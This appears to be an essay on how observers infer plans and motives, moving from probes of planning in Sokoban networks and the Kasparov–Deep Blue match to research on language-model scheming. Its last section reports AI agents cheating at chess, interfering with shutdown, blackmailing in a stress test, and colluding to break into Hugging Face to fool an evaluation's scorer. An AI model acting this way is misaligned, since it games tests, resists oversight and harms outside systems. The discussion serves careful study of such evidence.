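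The researchers guessed that a plan would specify whether the agent will later step onto each square, and from which direction, and whether it will push a box off that square, and which way. They trained probes to predict these facts from the activations for a single square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, yet the probes did far better than similar ones that received the square's visible contents instead. Their predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

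The arrows changed as the network computed. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In one example, the network started with a direct route that was impossible and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately. The network began to benefit from extra computation at about the point in training when these representations formed.

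To test whether the network used the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agent then solved the level by the long route.

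| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe's patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's path, probe's patterns | Box's path, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and success varied widely between them, perhaps because some happened to steer the agent away from the short route. The clearest result is therefore the one for the box's path in layer 3. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, but in their examples the decoded arrows continued along it past the marked part, so the network had computed the rest itself.

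*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a representation in a similar network that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. This gives the network more time to compute before it pushes a box, and the researchers showed that training encourages it. Because the circling looks aimless, an observer could easily miss the plan, although people usually worry more about seeing a plan where there is none.

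A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains part of the mechanism. It reports that some groups of activations store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square, and that learned connections extend these paths one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another path can form. This mechanism explains a good part of the intelligence that the word "plan" assumes, which Dennett would call a loan of intelligence.

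### Planning against somebody

Sokoban has no opponent. A push always has the same effect, so a single path is a complete plan, whereas a plan for a contest has to allow for the opponent's different possible replies. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but its ghosts are at best very simple opponents. None of these experiments tests whether a network represents what an opponent believes, or whether it can plan to change those beliefs.

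Kuhn's poker showed that a bluff doesn't necessarily require either. To show that a network's bluffs depend on a forecast, researchers would have to find a representation of the opponent's reply, change it from "fold" to "call", and see whether the network stopped bluffing. If it kept bluffing at the same rate, the bluffs probably came from a fixed policy like Kuhn's.

Reading out a goal is even harder when a system has to predict others. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained to predict the behaviour of agents that pursued a series of subgoals. Nobody labelled the subgoals, but probes could read them from the network's deeper layers with about 50 percent accuracy. The network represented these subgoals to predict what the agents would do. Similarly, a goal decoded from a program during a contest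 could be its opponent's.

Language models learn from text by people with all sorts of aims, so this caution applies to them too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes could recover an agent's position, the location of its goal and several of its planned actions, both before and after the agent reasoned in words. The planned actions are the more interesting finding. Any agent that had understood its task would need to represent the location of the goal, even if its instructions were to stay away from it. (What such agents write about their own reasons is a different kind of evidence.)

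### A classifier for goals in general

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness itself, without looking for a particular plan. They began with artificial environments of ten states and four actions, where they could generate policies in two ways. They chose some policies at random and calculated others to be the best for a randomly chosen reward. The goal-directedness of a policy is then

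G = P(policy | calculated for a reward) / P(policy | chosen at random).

A classifier can estimate this ratio. If the two kinds of policy are equally common and the classifier gives a probability p that a policy was calculated for a reward, then G = p / (1 − p). For example, if p is 80 percent, G is 4. Unlike MEG, this method doesn't require the observer to name a goal. The most useful clue was whether the policy kept the agent in the same state forever, which random policies did more often. Policies calculated for a reward tended to pass through states with more ways out.

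Xu and Rivera also wanted to distinguish policies for sparse rewards, which only a few events earn, from policies for dense rewards, which every event affects, because they reasoned that sparse rewards call for looking further ahead. Their classifiers weren't good enough for this in the artificial environments, so they tried an analogous distinction in the language model Llama 2. They trained copies of the model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. For the dense version, they corrected the model's prediction of every token (a word or part of a word), and for the sparse version, they corrected one random token per solution. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart by their activations. On copies trained on a different set of problems, it ranked those corrected on one token per solution as the most sparsely trained, followed by those corrected on ten and then the dense ones.

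The classifier had therefore found something that carries over from one set of problems to another, but that may be a trace of the training setup rather than goal-directedness. All the copies were learning to reproduce worked solutions, and it is hard to see why correcting fewer tokens would give a model more of a goal. If a solution has 100 tokens, the dense copy receives 100 times as many corrections from it as the sparse copy, and the classifier may be detecting how much these corrections have changed the network. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed standard to check their classifiers against and that their simplifications may allow other explanations. A useful control would be to give the dense copy one solution for every 100 that the sparse copy receives. If the classifier could still tell them apart, the number of corrections wouldn't be the explanation.

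Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more basic objection, that different networks may pursue the same goal in entirely different ways and so share no internal sign of it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that probes could not tell from the networks' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task each had learned. This result doesn't count for much against the work on Leela and Sokoban, where each probe read the activations of a single network and didn't need a sign common to all networks. Sorting points into two groups also barely counts as pursuing a goal.

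They also argue that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. A mouse may have learned to search for cheese while representing only something yellow. Dennett raised the same difficulty with his example of a vending machine in Panama.

This second argument does affect the experiments on planning, which show that some networks compute ahead, so a table of stored answers like Block's explains their play poorly. But the same computation could serve different goals. When Bush and colleagues redirected the Sokoban agent, it still solved the level, which suggests that the route was a means to getting the boxes onto the targets. The designers wanted the boxes there, so their goal and the network's agreed in every level. A network that had learned a different goal, such as covering every square of a certain colour, would produce the same arrows as long as those squares were always the targets.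 To tell which goal it had, researchers would have to put that colour on squares that weren't targets and see where the arrows led.

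## Why does each side think the other planned its moves?

Researchers could read and change the Sokoban network's activations, but Garry Kasparov had only the moves on the board to judge by when he played Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, in New York in May 1997. Kasparov, then the world champion, lost the six-game match by 3½ to 2½, and during it he suggested that people might have been choosing moves for the machine. Spectators and IBM's engineers saw hidden reasons in his moves too. People have read a plan into three moves from the match, though each seems to have had a different source.

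### Three moves from 1997

To choose a move, Deep Blue first checked its opening book, which held a few thousand positions with recommended moves. If the position was there, it played the recommended move without calculating. Otherwise it used the "extended book", a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games, to give bonuses of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had often chosen with success. An unusually large bonus could decide the move without a search. If neither book decided the move, Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second and played the move with the best score.

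Near the end of game 1, Deep Blue was clearly losing. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told the radio producer Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the machine was calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to a completely different and very bad one. This was its 44th move, and the team resigned immediately. Campbell said a bug had made the machine play at random. By another account, the program couldn't choose a move and used a fail-safe. The designers may have wanted such a fallback so that the machine would always play something, but nobody had a reason for this particular move.

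Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. They had plenty to analyse, as the grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 analysis in ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* follows one alternative, a rook check, as far as move 60. Boyd (2015) quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who argued that Kasparov took the strange move for "a sign of superior intelligence" and that it badly shook his confidence. But Kasparov told Foo, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play.

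The bug's existence is fairly well supported, since an engineer has little reason to invent a fault in his own machine. Its effect on Kasparov is much less certain, and Campbell himself presented that part as a theory.

The team fixed the bug before game 2, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, so it shouldn't explain anything that happened in that game. But the two games are easy to mix up. In a 2012 article for Wired, Finley described a refined defensive move that had sent Kasparov "into a tizzy", then reported that a designer had traced the move to a bug. Finley's description fits the play in game 2, even though the bug occurred in game 1.

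Kasparov had his own plan for game 2. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write in *A new era* that he chose a variation just before the game that the computer wouldn't find in its database. The plan failed. According to the designers, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the opening book and the next eight automatically from the extended book. It left known positions only when Kasparov played a new move on move 19, and after that it had no help from either book.

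By move 36, Deep Blue could have moved its queen to b6 and won two pawns, but this would have given Kasparov strong counterplay. Greengard says that Kasparov had set one of the traps that computers always fell for. Deep Blue exchanged pawns instead, and on move 37 it moved its bishop to e4, which left Kasparov without active play. He resigned eight moves later. The next day his team told him that Deep Blue had made a mistake near the end, and that he could have forced a draw by giving check indefinitely.

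After game 3, Kasparov argued that only the world's top players could find 37.Be4, yet the same opponent had missed an easy draw. He suggested that people might have been making moves for the machine.

Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, offer a simpler explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on this move instead of its usual three. It was going to play the queen move until that move "failed low", meaning that further search gave it a lower score than expected. Deep Blue kept searching and found that the bishop move kept its material gains without giving Kasparov compensation. All this was within its search horizon, the depth to which it could look ahead, but the draw was a few turns beyond that.

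If each extra turn multiplies the work by six, which is a reasonable guess for a good chess program, looking three turns further takes 216 times as long. A three-minute search would then need nearly 11 hours. A machine can therefore find a move that astonishes a world champion and, minutes later, overlook something slightly further ahead. Missing the draw was also poor evidence for or against human intervention, since Kasparov missed it too.

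So 37.Be4 most likely came from optimising the specification. The logs are weaker evidence for this than they would have been if IBM had handed them over after the game. Kasparov still hadn't received the complete printouts he had asked for when Schaeffer and Plaat were writing, and The Conversation reports that IBM released the detailed logs only after it had decommissioned the machine. Still, the main evidence for human help was the quality of the move, and Kasparov himself credited the machine soon afterwards, writing that it had shown "a very human sense of danger".

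The last game began with the score level. On move 7, Kasparov pushed a pawn to h6, attacking a knight, when the usual order was to develop his bishop first. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn on e6. Kasparov's king never reached safety, and he resigned after 19 moves.

Programs of that time usually couldn't judge this sacrifice, and some programmers had even forbidden it. Deep Blue reportedly played it because the team had put it in the opening book. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who advised the team, later said that they had worked on this variation that same morning. But strong players had made the same sacrifice before, so the extended book might have led Deep Blue to it even without that entry. In a 1996 game, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book, and the extended book alone kept it on well-known paths until move 13. Either way, the idea came from people,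 but only an entry in the opening book could show that somebody had prepared it for this match.

People also disagree about whether Kasparov planned his pawn move. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order, and they cited the horror on his face when he realised what he had done. Some spectators supposed he had a refutation ready. In ChessBase's *What is Garry up to?*, Kasparov says he knew the move could provoke the sacrifice. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he expected the knight to retreat because he assumed his move wasn't in the machine's opening book. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's architecture, also thought the pawn move might have been a deliberate anti-computer move.

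A player's later explanation of his worst defeat isn't strong evidence, but this one fits the anti-computer strategy he had followed all week. His look of horror is consistent with both accounts, since he would have been just as dismayed if his gamble had failed.

### Why the other side looks so well organised

The political scientist Robert Jervis looked at similar mistakes between governments. His *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) proposed 14 hypotheses about how states misjudge each other's intentions. He defined intentions as the ways a state feels it will act in a wide range of future circumstances, and noted that these are usually not well-developed plans.

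Jervis's ninth hypothesis is that people see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They fit too many events into one pattern and are reluctant to admit that some don't belong. They also underestimate how much of the other side's policy results from internal bargaining, misunderstandings or subordinates ignoring instructions. Jervis attributes this mainly to unfamiliarity. An outsider sees only the finished policy and looks for a rational explanation of it, even though he knows that no such explanation would account for his own side's policies.

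Both sides in a dispute can make this mistake about each other. Jervis cites research suggesting that unions and managers each tend to believe, wrongly, that the other side is controlled from higher up. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined than their own.

Kasparov's opponent was also less unified than it seemed to him. Besides the engineers, a grandmaster had worked full-time on the machine's chess knowledge, several others had tested it, and a neural network specialist had apparently helped to tune the scores it gave to positions. A random move in game 1, a deep search in game 2 and a book move in game 6 need not have been related, but they could easily look like the work of one mind to a player who faced them all in one week.

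Jervis also proposed, in his eighth hypothesis, that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He gave three example reasons. Some officials feel it is their job to be suspicious of every other state. Decision-makers often think it is safer to assume hostility in doubtful cases. And people who don't feel they threaten anybody find it hard to believe that others might fear them, so they overlook fear as a motive.

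The eleventh hypothesis is that when others do what we want, we tend to overestimate how far they are responding to us. When they do something harmful, we usually attribute it to their own motives and assume that they intended the harm. The engineers wanted Kasparov to lose, and Campbell's theory traced his collapse to something their own machine had done. The theory may be right, but Jervis would have expected this sort of explanation from the engineers, because they knew their own part of the story best.

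### Ambiguous evidence is not a bias

Kasparov's error doesn't necessarily show that he was biased. Jervis warned against being quick to call such errors cognitive distortions. A person looking with one eye can't tell a nearby golf ball from a basketball further away if both produce the same image on the retina, and nobody would call the wrong guess a distortion. Jervis thought that such cases are rare in vision but frequent in international politics, where noise and deception surround clues to intentions.

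For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War, for example, most European statesmen believed that Bismarck had aggressive plans. His main goal was to protect the status quo, but his manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier manoeuvres to prepare for war.

Being right doesn't show that somebody reasoned better. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but in Jervis's view both interpreted ambiguous news to fit what they already believed. Scientists do the same with odd results, and they would make no progress if they gave up a well-supported theory every time an observation disagreed with it.

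Kasparov had better grounds for suspicion than a few surprising moves. IBM was both his opponent and the match sponsor, paid the officials, and had prepared in secret. Schaeffer and Plaat agree that he had a point, although they don't doubt the officials' integrity and add that the same arrangement hadn't bothered him when he won in 1996. His mistake seems to have been judging Deep Blue by commercial chess programs and refusing to believe that it could play much better than they did.

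In his last hypothesis, Jervis says that people often forget that evidence which fits their own theory may fit another equally well. In 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic, took the ships' course as confirmation, and were surprised when Germany invaded Norway. Until then, the course had fit both plans. Jervis observed that the longer two routes coincide, the more information it takes to tell where the ships are going. Similarly, bait in a chess trap may look like an ordinary mistake for ten moves.

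Jervis worked from historical examples and psychological experiments. Keren Yarhi-Milo's test in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) was more systematic. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials, to study British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

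She compared three accounts of how observers infer an adversary's political intentions. In the first, they look at costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, because a state can make costless gestures whatever its intentions. In the second, they look at military strength, especially large changes in it. In her own account, the selective attention thesis, what observers look at depends on who they are. Leaders rely on their existing theories and on vivid information, such as impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies rely on the adversary's weapons, because they spend their time counting them.

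Yarhi-Milo's findings fit the third account better than the other two. On this view, when an adversary makes a concession, leaders who already distrust it may dismiss the concession as a trick or as something done for domestic reasons, even if it involved a serious sacrifice. Yarhi-Milo didn't try to judge whether the assessments were correct, because that would require knowing what the German and Soviet leaders believed they intended. The study is therefore evidence about what people use to judge an adversary's intentions, not about how often they judge correctly.

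Something similar probably happened in New York, where each side drew its conclusions from the evidence it had. Kasparov's evidence was more vivid, since he saw his opponent across the board refuse his bait. The engineers had a record of times and scores.

### When both sides are right, or neither is

When each side accuses the other of planning, the accusations often concern different moves, so one can be true whether or not the other is. In game 6, Kasparov may have pushed his pawn hoping to steer the machine into a bad retreat, and the team may already have prepared the sacrifice that punished the push. If both reports are right, each side had planned its move. If he mixed up his moves and the extended book supplied the sacrifice automatically, neither side had planned anything for the occasion, but spectators would have seen the same game.

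Suppose each side independently had a 30 percent chance of having a plan. The chance that both had one is then 9 percent, and the chance that neither did is 49 percent. Discovering that one side had a plan would leave the chance that the other did at 30 percent.

A party that suspects a plot may start plotting in self-defence. Jervis mentions the spirals that result when each side fails to see that the other is acting out of fear. A false accusation of plotting can therefore become true later, partly because someone made it. Sometimes two sides also harm a third without either planning it, as with the pricing programs that kept each other's prices high.

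Claims about the same move, by contrast, may conflict. "A grandmaster chose 37.Be4" and "the search chose 37.Be4" can't both be complete explanations of the move. But both kinds of explanation can be false for another move, as they are for the random move in game 1.

### How much an odd move proves

Suppose a player thinks, before a game starts, that there is a 10 percent chance that the opponent has planned a trap. On a particular move, which the player has picked out in advance, the opponent does something odd. Suppose such a move has a 20 percent chance of appearing there if there is a trap and a 2 percent chance if there isn't. Bayes' rule gives

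P(trap | odd move) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.038 = 53%.

One odd move has raised the suspicion from unlikely to slightly more likely than not, which seems about right for evidence ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

People rarely pick the move in advance, however. They go through the game afterwards and stop at the strangest thing they find. If the opponent made 40 moves and each had a 2 percent chance of looking odd without any plan, the chance that at least one of them would look odd is

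1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%.

So an innocent game will contain such a move more often than not. Even if a trap would have been certain to produce one, the probability of a trap is now only

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.55) = 17%.

Assuming that a trap would certainly produce an odd move favours the accuser. If a trap raised the chance of an odd move to 20 percent on a single move and left it at 2 percent on the other 39, finding an odd move would put the probability of a trap at about 11 percent. Searching a whole match weakens the evidence further. Over 200 moves, an odd one is almost certain to turn up without a plan, so finding it leaves the probability at about 10 percent, where it started.

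A suspicion formed afterwards can still have some value. If each move in an unplanned game had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being such a move, about 0.4 percent of 40-move games would contain one. Under the same generous assumption, the probability of a trap would then be 97 percent. The strength of the suspicion depends on how often such moves occur without a plan, and an outsider may know very little about that.

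Kasparov's suspicion of human help in game 2 shows how much depends on the estimated chance that an unaided machine would make the same move. Suppose he gave a 5 percent chance to human help, thought that a helper would find the bishop move half the time, and thought from his experience of other programs that an unaided machine would find it once in a thousand. The probability of human help would then be 96 percent. But if Deep Blue could find the move half the time when it searched for 15 minutes, the probability would stay at 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and he may never have reasoned this way, but a fair-minded person could reach a confident accusation from one wrong belief about what the machine could do.

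### Guarding against a plan without believing in it

A player who thinks there is a 17 percent chance of a trap should believe there probably isn't one, but taking precautions may still be sensible. If the player would lose 10 units by falling into the trap and 1 unit by taking a precaution that always works, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of a trap is above 10 percent. The player can take it without accusing anybody of setting a trap.

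Jervis qualified his own hypothesis by noting that decision-makers who overestimate hostility wouldn't necessarily do better by correcting the error, because mistaking an aggressor for a friend may do far more harm than mistaking a friend for an aggressor. They have to weigh how harmful each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

But a harmless opponent may see a precaution as hostile and respond in kind. Suppose that this adds a loss of 2 units whenever there was no plan. At a 17 percent chance of a trap, taking the precaution would lose 1 + 0.83 × 2 = 2.66 units on average and save only 1.7, so it is no longer worth taking. With these numbers, the chance of a trap would have to be above 25 percent. Quiet precautions, or ones that an innocent party wouldn't mind, avoid most of this problem.

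Kasparov's resignation in game 2 shows what can happen when a player relies on a belief about the opponent instead of checking the position. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov didn't look for the draw because he assumed the computer wouldn't have allowed one, though he might have tried for it against a person. Playing on could not have lowered his score. Even a 5 percent chance of a draw would have added 0.025 of a point to his expected score, and an actual draw would have levelled the match at 3–3 if the other results had stayed the same, which nobody can know.

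In game 6 he seems to have relied on the opposite belief. If his own account is right, he risked the deciding game on the assumption that the machine would avoid giving up a piece, when the most he could gain was a comfortable position.

### What would test the claim

The best evidence of a plan, or of its absence, is a record made before the result was known. Before game 6, the team could have given the arbiter a sealed copy of the opening book. The arbiter could then have checked after the game whether the sacrifice was in it, and a dated history of changes would have shown who added it and when. The team could also have given the arbiter the machine's log after every game. When Kasparov asked for a rematch, he wanted an independent organiser and the logs of ten earlier games played in front of his representative, which would have helped a good deal, but IBM declined to play.

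The same standard applies to people. If Kasparov had written down that morning that he would push the pawn and expected the knight to retreat, his note would be much better evidence than anything he has said since. Jervis similarly recommended that governments work out in advance what would count for and against their theories, so that they know what should surprise them. He also suggested assigning someone to argue for the unpopular interpretation, ideally someone who believes it.

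Another test is whether the machine could have found the move by itself. An investigator can give the position to a similar program and let it search deeper and deeper. If it chooses the queen move at first but switches to the bishop move at a depth Deep Blue could reach in 15 minutes, the move can be explained without a hidden grandmaster. A program that can't search deeply enough is a poor test. Kasparov wrote weeks after the match that no other program in the world could evaluate the position correctly, but those programs were slower, so their failure was weak evidence about Deep Blue. Success can also be misleading. Modern programs recognise the knight sacrifice in game 6 as the best move without an opening book, but this doesn't show that a 1997 machine could have done so.

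The engineers can test what a move depended on by replaying the position with something changed. For game 1, they could repair the bug and see whether the strange rook move disappears. For game 6, they could delete the sacrifice from the opening book, then switch off the extended book as well, checking after each change whether the knight retreats. They could also have Kasparov develop his bishop instead of pushing the pawn. If the program was answering his mistake, it should no longer sacrifice the knight.

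To test whether a player laid a trap, the most useful replay starts just after the bait and has the opponent decline it. If the player was counting on the opponent to take the bait, it should end up worse off than if it had made a normal move. If it does just as well, the supposed bait was probably a good move anyway. One replay isn't enough, because large parallel machines don't always repeat their choices exactly.

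None of this can be done with Deep Blue now, since IBM retired it after the match. Even if it could, some replays wouldn't answer Kasparov's question about who was choosing the moves. If an investigator removed Black's counterplay in game 2 and Deep Blue then won the two pawns, this would suggest that 37.Be4 was meant to prevent counterplay, but a grandmaster secretly choosing the moves would also have switched to winning the pawns. To tell the two apart, the investigator would have to run the machine where nobody could interfere with it.

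## How are the motives of language model agents established?

Deep Blue's logs contain moves, times and scores. Language model agents often leave records that look far more revealing, because many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. An agent that cheats on a test may have written beforehand that it was going to cheat, and why. Investigators can also change the agent's instructions and run it again, or ask the developer what behaviour the training rewarded. But in 2025 a group at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that researchers were drawing stronger conclusions about models' motives than their evidence could support.

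### What went wrong with the apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The ape research also began with exciting results. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". This sounds like an invented phrase, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird.

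The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous sentence, 16 signs long, just asked for an orange over and over. The records fitted well with the mundane explanation that Nim made signs almost at random until he got what he wanted. Earlier researchers hadn't tested this explanation.

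Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in research on scheming, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep machines out) and pretended to be blind. People who tell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't check what else the researcher suggested.

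Other studies had controls that couldn't support their conclusions. In one, a model did worse on questions about dangerous subjects when researchers told it to give wrong answers than when they told it to answer correctly. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the result shows only that the model follows instructions.

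They also thought that the field lacked a theory of what would count as scheming. Many experiments give a model one goal and then reveal a reason to pursue another, without explaining which it ought to follow. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other, but some experiments on scheming have the same structure with a more frightening story. This is a good argument about motives, but it does not show that the behaviour is less dangerous. A model that sometimes disables its off switch because its instructions conflict may do as much harm as one that does so to preserve itself.

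Their last complaint was about one paper's wording. It reported that language models often "know" when somebody is evaluating them, because they could tell whether a transcript came from a test. But a model that can do this doesn't necessarily recognise when it is being tested itself, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes can't necessarily tell whether its own computer is indoors.

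Summerfield and colleagues didn't claim that models can't scheme. They called for better experiments because they thought the risk was serious.

### What one counterexample can show

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had worked on four of the criticised papers. He welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, but argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. A study of how likely a model is to misbehave badly needs controls, because it is easy to make a model do almost anything by instructing it to. A study of whether a model can do something may need only one demonstration, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be luck. Controls matter least when researchers are looking for failures, because they are testing a claim such as "the model always acts in line with its specification", which a single counterexample refutes.

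The logic is sound, and the opposite result is much harder to establish. If a model breaks its specification in one run out of a hundred, the chance that 300 runs will all look fine is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

So 300 clean runs are decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but they can't show that it is zero.

However, a counterexample doesn't show why a model acted as it did. In one experiment, a model acting as a company's assistant blackmailed an employee who was having an affair. It might have been trying to protect its goal, or continuing the story in the way such stories usually go. Summerfield and colleagues note that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Hubinger replied that the study was prominently labelled as a stress test, not normal use. This is a fair defence of the study. A developer can use the result to fix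 the model without knowing why it happened, but the result is still weak evidence of the model's motive.

Hubinger had less sympathy for the complaint about wording. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray his friends on stage is not evidence of his own desires. Hubinger thought the comparison supported the language they objected to. If a model plays characters that have beliefs and desires, it makes sense to describe the characters that way, and people mostly deal with the default assistant character. This is close to Dennett's position. Deception also seems hard to study without such language, since deceiving somebody means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself. But a character that changes with the prompt is a poor guide to what the same model will do under another prompt, so researchers have to vary the prompt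 and observe how the model behaves.

### Two disputes about instructions

Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. According to Summerfield and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat by tampering with the game in 74 percent of its games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 percent. Models were especially likely to cheat when the instructions said they couldn't win by normal play.

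Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 cheated often. They object that Palisade also counted unexpected moves as cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse the engine. The model might equally have been playing badly, as Deep Blue did when a bug chose its rook move. By Palisade's standard, any weak player's mistakes would count as attempts to confuse the opponent.

The effect of the wording also has more than one possible explanation. "You can't win by normal play" gives the model information, but it may also sound like a hint that the experimenter wants something abnormal. Experimenters could separate these explanations by adding that the model should play fairly even if it loses. A model that took the sentence as a hint should then stop cheating, whereas a model set on winning might not. *ImpossibleBench* showed that stricter instructions can reduce cheating.

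In Palisade's other experiment, models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a command to shut down. Some interfered with the shutdown, even when explicitly instructed not to. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted. A model told to finish the problems and allow the shutdown can't do both, and it may prioritise the wrong one. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade replied that ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation, because some models in its later tests still interfered with the shutdown after it made the instructions clearer.

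Both results may be right, since they may involve different models or wording. Neither establishes what a model is trying to achieve when it resists. The table shows what results to expect under each of three explanations if researchers changed the experiment further.

| Explanation | Shutdown clearly takes priority | Problems already finished | Command stops only the program that supplies the problems |
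|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions conflict | Complies | Complies | May interfere |
| It wants to finish the problems | Interferes | Complies | Interferes |
| It wants to keep running | Interferes | Interferes | Complies |

Clarifying the priorities helps test the first explanation but can't distinguish between the other two. Compliance is also less conclusive than the table suggests. A model with a mild preference for finishing might still obey a firm instruction, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result shows only that any such preference was weaker than the instruction.

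### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the blackmail, this happened without a researcher writing a story to provoke it. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a known weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

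The obvious explanation was that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI had already stated that the models acted without malice and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) instead concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt inferred this after spending six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

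The agents had little need to look for the flags, because they had found a way to work them out without doing the tasks. Many had also concluded that their tasks were impossible. They were often right, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped to find records at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

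OpenAI hadn't included this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so someone who knew the real scoring rules would have had no reason to suspect this motive. The investigators had to find out what the agents believed before they could identify the agents' motive, as with Alice, who destroyed paintings because she thought she was creating them.

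### Counting the motives

To see how common the motive was, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and label the reasons each attacking agent had written down. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
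| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, because 97 and 89 add up to 186. The first explanation was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. When the AI reader had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

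This result is much less certain than the 97. Wijk and colleagues say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records for the solution or for clues about the scoring. They also didn't have time to check the labels carefully. If the reader wrongly listed the scorer as the main motive for 15 agents that mostly wanted solutions, the correct counts would be about 45 for each motive. The 100 were also not a random sample of the 700, so agents that joined at other times may have had other reasons.

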